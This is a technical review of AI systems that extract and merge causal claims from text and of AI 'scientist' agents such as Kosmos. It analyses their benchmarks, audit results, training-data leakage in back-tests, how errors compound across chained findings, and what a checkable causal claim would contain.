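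The calculation assumes that both studies represent the same population, that the causal graph is known, and that there are no hidden common causes. Adding the second study also doesn't always help. In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated cases, it narrowed the possibilities at least 30% of the time, often only slightly but sometimes by more than half. The calculation quickly becomes impractical with more causes, because the analyst has to consider every way an outcome could depend on them. There are 16 ways with two yes-or-no causes and about 4.3 billion with five.

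The paper proves that, for two independent yes-or-no causes of a yes-or-no outcome, the second study can never rule out the model in which the first cause affects as few people as possible. In the example, the second study can show that the treatment helps or harms at most 20% of patients, but no study of this kind could show that it helps or harms anyone.

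## AI systems that merge causal claims from text

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. He had read two sets of medical articles that did not cite each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and its platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Researchers now call combining findings in this way literature-based discovery.

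DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in 1989 in a randomized trial with 32 patients. Among those with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, 5 of 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks in a cold test, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Fish oil did not help patients whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease, such as scleroderma. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because groups this small would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time even if fish oil did nothing.

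Swanson's inference has the same form as the failed prediction that torcetrapib would prevent heart disease because it raised HDL. Thick blood could likewise be a result of Raynaud's, or the two could share a cause. In either case, thinning the blood would not help.

Joining claims from text adds another problem, because the same words can refer to different things. Exercise raises the heart rate for an hour or so, and people with a high resting heart rate are more likely to die of heart disease. A system that treats both as "high heart rate" could wrongly conclude that exercise causes heart disease, even though regular exercise lowers the resting rate. "Raynaud's" also covers different conditions, and fish oil seems to help with only one of them.

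### One large graph

Mahadevan (2025), in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models*, describes DEMOCRITUS, a program that collects causal claims on a much larger scale. The claims come from a language model's general knowledge rather than from particular articles. The program works in six steps:

1. Ask the language model for subtopics of a broad topic, then for subtopics of those, down to five levels.
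2. Ask for causal questions about each topic.
3. Ask for short causal statements about each topic.
4. Turn each statement into a cause, a relation and an effect, and join all of these into a graph.
5. Draw a map that places variables with similar wording and connections close together.
6. Store the result so that users can explore it or join it to graphs of other fields.

For example, the topic "macroeconomics" leads to a question about why the price of gold rises. One of the model's answers is that demand for gold as a safe investment raises its price, which becomes an arrow from "demand for gold as a safe-haven asset" to "price of gold rises". Another is that a weaker dollar leads to "higher gold prices". Every distinct phrase becomes a separate variable, so the two arrows point to different variables for the gold price.

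This is probably one reason the graphs are so fragmented. The biology graph has 36,720 variables but only 21,621 arrows, so it must have at least 15,099 separate pieces. The largest piece has 153 variables, or 0.4% of the total, and one of them is directly linked to 97 others. The map in step 5 may place related pieces side by side, but closeness on the map is not a causal claim and can't be used to calculate the effect of an intervention.

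Nobody has checked the arrows against data either. Mahadevan describes the graphs as hypotheses and warns that the map can make false claims look coherent. One planned test will add false statements, such as the claim that exercising less improves fitness. The hope is that these will stay at the edges of the graph while well-supported claims form its hubs.

This test could show that the graph tolerates isolated errors, but widely repeated errors are more worrying. All the statements come from one language model, so repeated statements don't independently confirm each other. For example, in 2005 the claim that raising HDL protects the heart would probably have been a hub. A position at the edge of the graph is not a sign of error either, because the average variable has only about one link.

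### Many local models

*PROMETHEUS* (Mahadevan, 2026) still extracts claims but no longer builds a single graph. It retrieves documents on a question and stores each claim, with its context and source, in a database table in a format called cSQL. It then builds a separate small model for each context, such as a population, a type of experiment or a narrow topic.

PROMETHEUS is meant to keep conflicting claims and record the conflict, because averaging them can destroy information. For example, a running shoe may be comfortable on short runs and painful on long ones. A single model that averaged these claims would rate the shoe as moderately comfortable, which is wrong for both distances. The design borrows from sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when local pieces of information fit together into a whole.

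Each local model is a table of scores. A row stands for a circumstance, such as storing wine in light, and a column for a possible result, such as a loss of resveratrol. In its simplest form, the score is

score = (n + αp) / (N + α),

where N is the number of claims in that context about the circumstance, n is the number that also mention the result, p is the score in the whole collection, and α determines how strongly small counts move towards p. Suppose p is 0.1 and α is 2. If 3 of 4 claims in one context mention the result, the score is 3.2/6 = 0.53. If 0 of 2 do so in another, it is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

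The scores in PROMETHEUS measure how often texts make a claim, not how often the effect occurs, so ten articles that repeat the result of one small experiment could count as ten claims. PROMETHEUS averages two scores if they are close and enough claims support them. Otherwise it keeps both and classifies the difference as a contradiction, a change over time, a difference between settings or a lack of evidence.

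### From red wine to a reported conflict

In one case study, Mahadevan asked the system to analyse ten recent studies on the health benefits of resveratrol, a compound in red wine. It retrieved 13 documents, extracted 4,057 claims and built 227 local models. The documents covered winemaking, cancer cells and allergic reactions as well as heart disease.

PROMETHEUS keeps laboratory results about resveratrol and claims about wine in separate models. Without this separation, a careless summarizer could combine the claim that red wine contains resveratrol with the claim that resveratrol slows the growth of cancer cells in a dish, and conclude that wine prevents cancer. PROMETHEUS can also represent the objection that little resveratrol reaches the rest of the body.

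The reported conflicts are less convincing. One concerns how light affects the stability of trans-resveratrol, the main natural form of the compound. The paper does not quote the conflicting sentences, so the passages in this table are invented.

| Step | Article on storage | Article on chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Bottles kept in bright light lost much of their trans-resveratrol. | Light influences how stable trans-resveratrol is. |
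| Extracted claim | Light exposure *reduces* stability | Light exposure *affects* stability |

PROMETHEUS marks this claim as "obstructed" and does not merge the versions, because some contexts use "reduces" and others use "affects". But a reduction is an effect, so the two statements don't contradict each other. It also flags the claim that resveratrol activates the enzyme SIRT1, because some contexts use "causes" and others use "increases".

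Differences in wording also produce opposite verdicts on what seems to be the same claim. In a case study of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, two entries on whether the drugs affect the risk of a paralysed bowel are marked as obstructed. A third entry, worded slightly differently, lists the drugs as protective, with agreement across several contexts.

PROMETHEUS also reports the average gap between the scores in each local model and those in the model of the whole collection. These gaps mostly reflect the size of the local model's table. The scores in each row add up to 1, so the average score in a table with k columns is 1/k. The model of the whole resveratrol collection has 3,813 columns, so most of its scores are close to zero, and the average gap for a local model with k columns should be about 1/k whatever the articles claim.

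| Local model | Columns (k) | 1/k | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism and cancer prevention | 66 | 0.0152 | 0.0149 |
| Fermentation temperature | 53 | 0.0189 | 0.0186 |
| Red wine and heart health | 38 | 0.0263 | 0.0260 |
| Scientific controversy and falsified data | 17 | 0.0588 | 0.0585 |

All ten gaps that the paper lists for resveratrol are within 2% of 1/k. Small models will therefore seem to differ from the collection more than large ones do. Of the 226 local models, 49 failed the comparison, and this size effect may explain some of those failures.

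The paper counts the claims, models and mismatches each run produces, and reports the cost of one run, on ocean temperatures, as about $1.24. It proposes but does not carry out the measurements a user would need most: whether the claims are extracted correctly, whether the conflicts are real, whether repeated runs agree, and whether experts find answers faster.

Four other case studies use numerical data, but they don't test the merging of claims either. In one, the system takes published figures on the warming caused by coloured microplastics in the air and calculates that white particles would cause 91% less warming. This is a reasonable use of the source's data. In another, it estimates the flow of the ancient Indus Valley's rivers without a drought that reduced it by 8.49%. It sets both normal flow and flow without the drought to 100, so the "effect" of 8.49 points just restates the published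 figure.

### Agents that divide the variables

*CausalSteward* (Tagliapietra, Marchioni and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model's knowledge with a dataset. Its AI agents first group variables that are likely to be causally connected. Within each group, one agent proposes arrows and another removes doubtful ones. FCI, a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, then looks for further links in the data. Finally, other agents propose links between the groups. All the agents can search the web or ask a human expert.

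In a small example with earthquake records, the reviewing agent sensibly rejected the chain year → month → day. When considering links between groups, an agent noted that building methods might make earthquakes deadlier in some places, but it left out an arrow from region to deaths. This was probably a mistake, because the data did not include building methods, and an effect that runs through an unrecorded variable should still appear as an arrow.

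The researchers tested CausalSteward on three simulated datasets, two on manufacturing and one on nerve pain. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest F1 score of the nine they tried, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

| | Manufacturing, small | Manufacturing, medium | Nerve pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 53 | 186 | 222 |
| True arrows | 108 | 553 | 770 |
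| F1 of best data-only method | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| F1 of CausalSteward | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Share of true arrows it found | 40% | 18% | 7% |
| Errors in its graph | 102 | 558 | 743 |

CausalSteward did far better than the data-only methods on manufacturing but much worse on nerve pain, where the data contain no hidden common causes. Its error counts are less impressive, because a graph with no arrows would have about 108, 553 and 770 errors. Much of the method's strength comes from drawing few arrows. In the nerve pain data, it drew very few, and about two thirds of them were correct.

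The results for a simpler language-model method are also hard to interpret. It scored 0.28 on the small manufacturing dataset with no false arrows, which implies that it found about 18 of the 108 arrows and missed about 90. That would be fewer errors than CausalSteward made, but the paper lists 315 errors for the simpler method.

### Letting data overrule the language model

In CausalSteward, FCI has to accept the arrows that the agents propose within a group. Tagliapietra and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a correct grouping, FCI would remove its own false links, but any false arrows from the agents would remain. If the agents wrongly proposed 2% of 1,000 possible arrows, the graph would contain about 20 false arrows however much data the analyst collected.

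A method can instead treat a suggestion as evidence. Suppose a language model's suggestion puts the odds of an arrow at 9 to 1, but the data are 100 times as likely without the arrow as with it. The odds then fall to 9 to 100, a probability of about 8%, whereas a fixed constraint would keep the arrow.

Long and colleagues proposed another approach in 2023, in which the language model answers only questions that the data leave open. In the earlier river example, independence tests can't distinguish rain → river → flooded cellars from the reversed chain, so the language model may choose the direction. But the method could reject an answer that rain and flooding both affect the river, because rain and flooding would then be independent, and they are dependent in the data.

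CausalSteward also needs a rule for when groups overlap and their graphs disagree. If one graph links two variables and another does not, it deletes the link, assuming that the second group must have contained a variable that explains the correlation. This is sound if the tests are correct, but a small sample can also hide a real link. If the graphs have arrows in opposite directions, CausalSteward replaces them with a double-headed arrow. For example, if stress causes insomnia in one graph and insomnia causes stress in another, then in the merged graph neither affects the other and both share a hidden cause, which was not in either original graph.

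### Did the model already know the answer?

A language model may have seen a benchmark's true graph during training. One example in *CausalSteward* is a textbook network from 1988 about lung disease. A model could succeed on such a graph by recalling it, and an agent that searches the web might find the answer there.

The published results don't settle how much memorization matters. The nerve pain graph has been public since 2019, yet CausalSteward found at most 7% of its arrows, so the language models did not simply reproduce it from memory. The manufacturing benchmark appeared in February 2025. Qwen3, released that April, had the highest F1 of the three language models tested on the small dataset, at 0.48, compared with 0.30 for o3-mini and 0.14 for the older GPT-4o-mini. Memorization could explain this pattern, but Qwen3 may also follow instructions better, as Tagliapietra and colleagues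 believe.

Replacing the variable names with letters would prevent recall, but it would also remove the legitimate knowledge the method relies on. A fairer test would use a system whose graph nobody has published, or findings that appeared after the model's training ended.

### When two claims may be merged

None of these systems has a rule that guarantees a merged graph preserves what each source claimed. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, give such a rule for models from human experts. For every variable that two models share, one model must be at least as detailed as the other, and the two must otherwise agree. In the strictest version, this means three things:

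- The variable's direct causes in the simpler model are the nearest variables upstream of it in the detailed model, ignoring any that the simpler model lacks.
- In the detailed model, every outside influence on the variable passes through those causes.
- If an experimenter set all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, the variable would also have the same value in both.

The merged model then takes each shared variable's mechanism from the more detailed model. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that every conclusion of either model still holds in the merged one. They also give looser versions, including one for models that agree only while certain unshared factors stay at their usual values.

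In their example of a failure, two experts on famine both think that rainfall affects crop yields and that yields affect famine. One thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing yields, while the other thinks it causes famine directly and does not affect yields. If an aid agency kept yields constant, ending the conflict would have no effect on famine according to the first expert but could reduce it according to the second. Neither model is a more detailed version of the other, so the agency can't merge them.

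The same conditions apply to the claims about light and resveratrol. Suppose the storage model is light → stability and the chemistry model is light → conversion → stability, where light converts trans-resveratrol into another form, cis-resveratrol. Light is the only cause in the storage model and the nearest shared cause in the chemistry model, so the first condition holds. The second fails if heat also drives the conversion in the chemistry model, because the storage model omits heat. The third requires numbers. The models conflict if a month in bright light destroys 30% of the compound in one and 80% in the other. The extracted claims use "reduces" and "affects" without giving amounts, so they are too vague to justify a merge or show a conflict.

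Alrajeh and colleagues assume that experts who use the same variable name mean the same thing. This assumption often fails for text. PROMETHEUS extracted a claim that the grape variety Muscat Bailey A produces more resveratrol and another that resveratrol intake activates SIRT1. Production is measured in milligrams per litre of wine, and intake in milligrams per day. If a wine contained 5 milligrams per litre and a study gave people 500 milligrams a day, someone would have to drink 100 litres of the wine a day to get the same dose. Joining the claims requires another model that connects production to intake and allows for any effect of the alcohol.

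### What each expert considered

An expert may also leave out an arrow without meaning to deny the effect. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2018) therefore records which possible causes each expert considered. One expert's account of a variable can replace another's if it covers at least the same possible causes and can reproduce all of the other account's results under some background conditions.

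In their example, an expert on a chemical reaction says that it needs at least 9 combined units of two ingredients in freezing conditions, 5 in cool ones and 4 in hot ones. An expert on how one of the ingredients forms never considered whether temperature affects the reaction itself, and says that it always needs 5. The reaction expert can explain this by supposing that conditions were cool. The ingredient expert knows that freezing produces 2 extra units of the ingredient, which the reaction expert never considered. The merged model takes each mechanism from the expert who studied it more fully. With 3 units of each ingredient before the extra 2, the total in freezing conditions is 8. The ingredient expert alone would predict a reaction because 8 is more than 5, but the merged model correctly predicts none because the reaction needs 9.

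This approach might also reconcile the famine experts. If one had never considered a direct effect of conflict on famine, and the other had never considered an effect of conflict on yields, the merged model could include both arrows. If either had studied the effect missing from their model and rejected it, the disagreement would remain.

The looser condition can be too permissive. A model in which the outcome equals some unexplained factor can reproduce almost any result by changing that factor each time. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest counting how many different background conditions an explanation needs and rejecting those that need too many. Merging can also create loops, which the method does not cover, even when neither original model contains one. For example, one model might have debt causing stress and poor sleep causing poor work, while another has stress causing poor sleep and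 poor work causing debt.

To use either set of conditions, an AI system would have to extract more than the causal claims in a text. DEMOCRITUS and PROMETHEUS mainly collect statements that one thing affects another, so a missing arrow may mean either that researchers tested for an effect and found none or that nobody tested for one. An article's methods section often shows which, because it lists the variables the researchers measured.

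## Checking the conclusions of AI scientists

Some AI systems analyse data and choose what to study next, as well as collecting claims from text. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) defines an AI scientist as a system with some autonomy that combines scientific knowledge, hypotheses, experiments and the revision of theories.

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, is one such system. A user gives it a dataset and a research goal. In a run of up to 12 hours, it does an average of 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches and reads about 1,500 papers. It stores summaries of the results in a shared record, which it uses to choose further tasks. Finally, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a program or a paper.

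### Single findings and joined conclusions

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by the system's developers, who took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
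| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that joins findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. But if interpretations were as reliable as data analyses, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

The 57.9% also measures only the inference step, because the scientists were told to assume that the findings behind an interpretation were correct and to judge whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from them. If a conclusion combines one data analysis with one finding from the literature, and errors are independent, the chance that both findings and the inference are sound is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%.

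One rejected interpretation concerned mice whose brains had cooled. One kind of fat made up 31.0% of a class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that the change could help preserve membranes in the cold. The scientist objected that the untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not differ from either group, and that the change might be too small to have that effect. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

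### An outside test of three hypotheses

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses about radiation biology that Kosmos had produced. One of them named two genes, OGT and CDO1, which the table lists separately. For each hypothesis, they calculated how well the proposed genes predicted the outcome, then repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes or sets of genes.

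| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict how strongly radiation activates the targets of p53, a protein that responds to damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
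| CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| A 12-gene score predicts relapse after prostate radiotherapy | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% | Ambiguous |

Concordance is the share of pairs of patients that the score puts in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nusrat and Nusrat called the last result ambiguous because 37% of the random scores had a hazard ratio at least as extreme. That comparison may not be informative, because the hazard ratio is per unit of the score, and a score that hardly varies between patients can have an extreme ratio by chance.

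"Refuted" is too strong for the first hypothesis. With four cell lines, even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in twelve. This test could therefore hardly have supported the hypothesis either.

The success of CDO1 is also less certain than it looks, because the test used the same data that Kosmos had analysed. In a set of 10,000 genes, about 39 would do as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a high correlation, it was bound to find a gene that did about this well. Testing CDO1 in new cell lines would show whether the correlation is real, but not whether changing the gene's activity would alter the response to radiation.

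### How errors add up

If each link in a chain of reasoning is right 85% of the time and errors are independent, all the links in a three-link chain are right 61% of the time (0.85³), and all the links in a five-link chain 44% of the time. A typical discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims. At the audit's overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five of them would be wrong, and the chance that all 25 are right would be about 0.3%. That chance matters only if the conclusion depends on every claim. If three independent findings each support the conclusion on their own, and each is right 85% of the time, all three would be wrong only 0.3% of the time.

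Even 61% is optimistic for a causal chain, because the conclusion can be false when every link is true. For example, torcetrapib raises HDL, and people with higher HDL have fewer heart attacks, but the drug did not prevent heart attacks.

Errors are often not independent. In another statement that the scientists rejected, Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a weak correlation look strong. Any other finding based on those values would be unreliable too. Suppose that three findings rely on one dataset, and that there is a 10% chance of a fault that makes all three wrong. Without that fault, each is wrong 5.6% of the time, independently of the others. Overall, each finding is still right 85% of the time.

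| | Independent errors | Shared dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All three findings are right | 61% | 76% |
| All three findings are wrong | 0.3% | 10% |

Shared errors therefore make a chain more likely to be correct, because it needs all three findings to be right. But when the three findings are meant to check each other, shared errors make it about 30 times as likely that all the checks fail together.

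A shared language model can have the same effect as a shared dataset. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared several models' forecasts on prediction-market questions. The models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for events before their training cutoffs and 0.62 for later events, so a second model's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate copies of one model audited an analysis and found real mistakes. But the paper warns that such copies may overlook the same errors, and it repeated two of the main analyses with another developer's model.

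### Predicting results that came later

In a time-split back-test, researchers give a system only evidence from before a certain date and score its predictions against later results. For example, they could give it everything published by the end of 2005 and have it predict the outcome of the torcetrapib trial, which ended in December 2006.

The training data of a language model trained in 2026 probably includes the results of that trial. This problem is called leakage, and even partial leakage can distort the score. Suppose a forecast made without leakage gives torcetrapib a 40% chance of failing. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the true outcome, to 70%, the score falls by 75%, to 0.09.

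Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve the problem, according to *BioStudyBench* (2026), so the benchmark uses only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it tests. Kosmos had reproduced the findings of a preprint on connections between neurons, but its models might have seen the preprint in training. Mitchener and colleagues therefore ran Kosmos again with models trained before the preprint appeared, and it still reproduced both main findings.

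Researchers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable, because models also legitimately know more about events close to the cutoff. The study scored five leading models only on questions resolved after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a difference the usual check would have treated as leakage.

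They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot identify the amount of leakage, however many questions there are. Identifying it takes outside information, such as an older model trained before any of the questions were resolved. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.06 worse on questions after its cutoff than on those before it, and the older model's score is 0.04 worse across the same two sets of questions. The remaining 0.02 is due to leakage, provided that legitimate knowledge fades equally fast in both models.

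Medical back-tests have given mixed results. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four models whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. It scored how well they ranked the trials, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Claude scored about 0.90 on the main test set but 0.72 on trials resolved after the training cutoffs, and DeepSeek's score fell from 0.72 to 0.57. The scores may have dropped because the models could not recall the outcomes of the later trials, or because those trials were harder to predict.

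In contrast, *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found almost no change in predictions of new drug targets (−0.007 on the same scale, interval −0.035 to 0.021). But some of the later trials had been announced before the cutoff, which could hide a drop. Questions from after the cutoff can also be easier. In *Proof of Time* (2026), several models scored more than 10 percentage points higher on them, which leakage cannot explain.

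Web search is another source of leakage. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked DeepSeek R1 yes-or-no questions about papers newer than its training data. The model scored 0.48 without web search, 0.58 with it, and 0.49 when the search had a date cutoff.

Publication bias can distort the score even without leakage. Suppose a system proposes 100 causal links, of which 30 are real, and researchers test them all. If they publish 90% of the positive results and 30% of the negative ones, the literature will contain 27 successes and 21 failures. The system will seem right 56% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

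Some back-tests don't distinguish positive results from negative ones. *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026) counts a predicted pair of biomedical terms as validated if the two appear together in later literature. A paper reporting that fish oil does not help treat a disease would therefore count in favour of a prediction that it does.

The score also depends on which other hypotheses the predictions are compared with. That paper compares its predictions with random pairs of terms that had not yet appeared together. Suppose 5% of random pairs appear together within a few years, but 20% of pairs of heavily studied genes and diseases do. A system with a 20% success rate would seem four times as good as chance, even if it had only learned which topics were popular. *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (2025) uses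 harder alternatives, which connect the same two concepts through intermediate steps that looked plausible at the time but did not appear in the later literature on the link.

### Evaluations from 2026

A benchmark can avoid leakage by generating its own answers. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) attached causal mechanisms from 244 papers to 150 independently collected datasets. The datasets supplied realistic conditions, and the mechanisms determined the outcomes. In each of 300 tasks, an AI agent studied part of the data and described the mechanism in words. A separate language model then read only this description and predicted whether changing one condition would make the outcome rise, fall or stay the same.

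| Description given to the second model | Correct, easy tasks | Correct, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best general agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2, with the same model | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Mechanism from the wrong task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No description | 16.7% | 16.8% |

This is a better test of causal understanding than predicting held-out correlations, because each question is about the effect of changing one condition. The best agent got much of the mechanism right, but a workflow designed for science did no better than a general agent using the same model. Some of the shortfall comes from unfinished work, since the general agents failed to give a valid answer in 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the setup. Supplying summaries of patterns in the data raised accuracy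 by 10 percentage points on 40 of the tasks, which suggests the agents had overlooked useful evidence. GPT-6 Astra and other newer models may do better.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains and classified the steps in the agents' written reasoning. In 68% of these records, the agent gathered some evidence but did not use it. The agent revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%. In the hardest domains, the chance that four to six attempts at a task would all succeed was below 5%.

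The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, which are old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the classifying. In addition, written reasoning does not always show what produced an answer.

Zhang and Li change the data to see whether an AI's answer changes too, instead of relying on its written reasoning. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) uses 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

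Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. In just 41% of cases, they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was missing and also followed the evidence when it was reversed. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was not in the dataset, but chose that gene anyway as "the only option left".

A scientist might also distrust data that contradicted well-known biology, but most of the agents that kept their original answer never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. This suggests that the agents could analyse the data but often relied on memory instead. An AI scientist that does this may present a result it remembers from the literature as a new finding from the data, and so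 count the same evidence twice.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 participants provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Authors had predicted the absence of an effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model predicted it even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where authors had predicted it, none of the models did. Publication bias in the training data is one possible reason. A system that rarely predicts the absence of an effect may also draw too many arrows in a causal graph.

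Language models were also poor substitutes for the scientists as judges. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, and the models rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own.

### What a checkable claim would contain

Some newer AI scientists keep better records of their work. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, which links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. Its developers checked whether the cited sources supported the idea behind each claim, whether the code tested that idea and whether the results supported the conclusion. Across three projects, they could not verify 26 of XCIENTIST's 362 links (7%), compared with 172 of 344 (50%) for three other AI scientists. They confirmed 3 mismatches for XCIENTIST and 14 for the others. The audit was not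 independent, and a claim with complete records can still be false.

Causal claims need further information before they can be checked. In one run, Kosmos used Mendelian randomization, the method behind many of the formulaic papers described earlier, and concluded that higher blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. The table shows what a checkable version of this claim would contain.

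| Part of the claim | In the SOD2 example |
|---|---|
| Sources | A genetic study of blood proteins and another of T1, a measurement from heart scans |
| Populations | European patients, with both studies drawing on the same cohort |
| Graph | Gene variant → SOD2 → scarring → T1, with no other route from the variant to T1 |
| Derivation | The variant's effect on T1 divided by its effect on SOD2 |
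| Untested assumptions | The variant affects the heart only through SOD2 in the blood, and a change in T1 reflects scarring rather than swelling |
| Back-test record | None yet, although laboratory experiments had begun |

Human analysts had found almost the same effect as Kosmos (−0.258 compared with −0.231). But they used the same data and general method, so their agreement tests the calculation rather than the assumptions. Kosmos also suggested that the variant disrupts a binding site for a small RNA, but the variant does not overlap any predicted site for that RNA.

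A back-test record should include every hypothesis the system generated, even those it dropped. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a success like CDO1 was one of three attempts or one of 10,000. The record should also separate single findings from conclusions that combine findings, since Kosmos did much worse on the combined conclusions.

Software can check the derivation by rerunning the code, confirming that the result matches the report, and using identifiability algorithms to decide whether the formula follows from the graph. It cannot determine whether the variant affects the heart in some other way. In 2005, a program could have confirmed that torcetrapib would prevent heart attacks if HDL protected the heart and the drug had no other effects, but this check would not have revealed that the drug also raised blood pressure.
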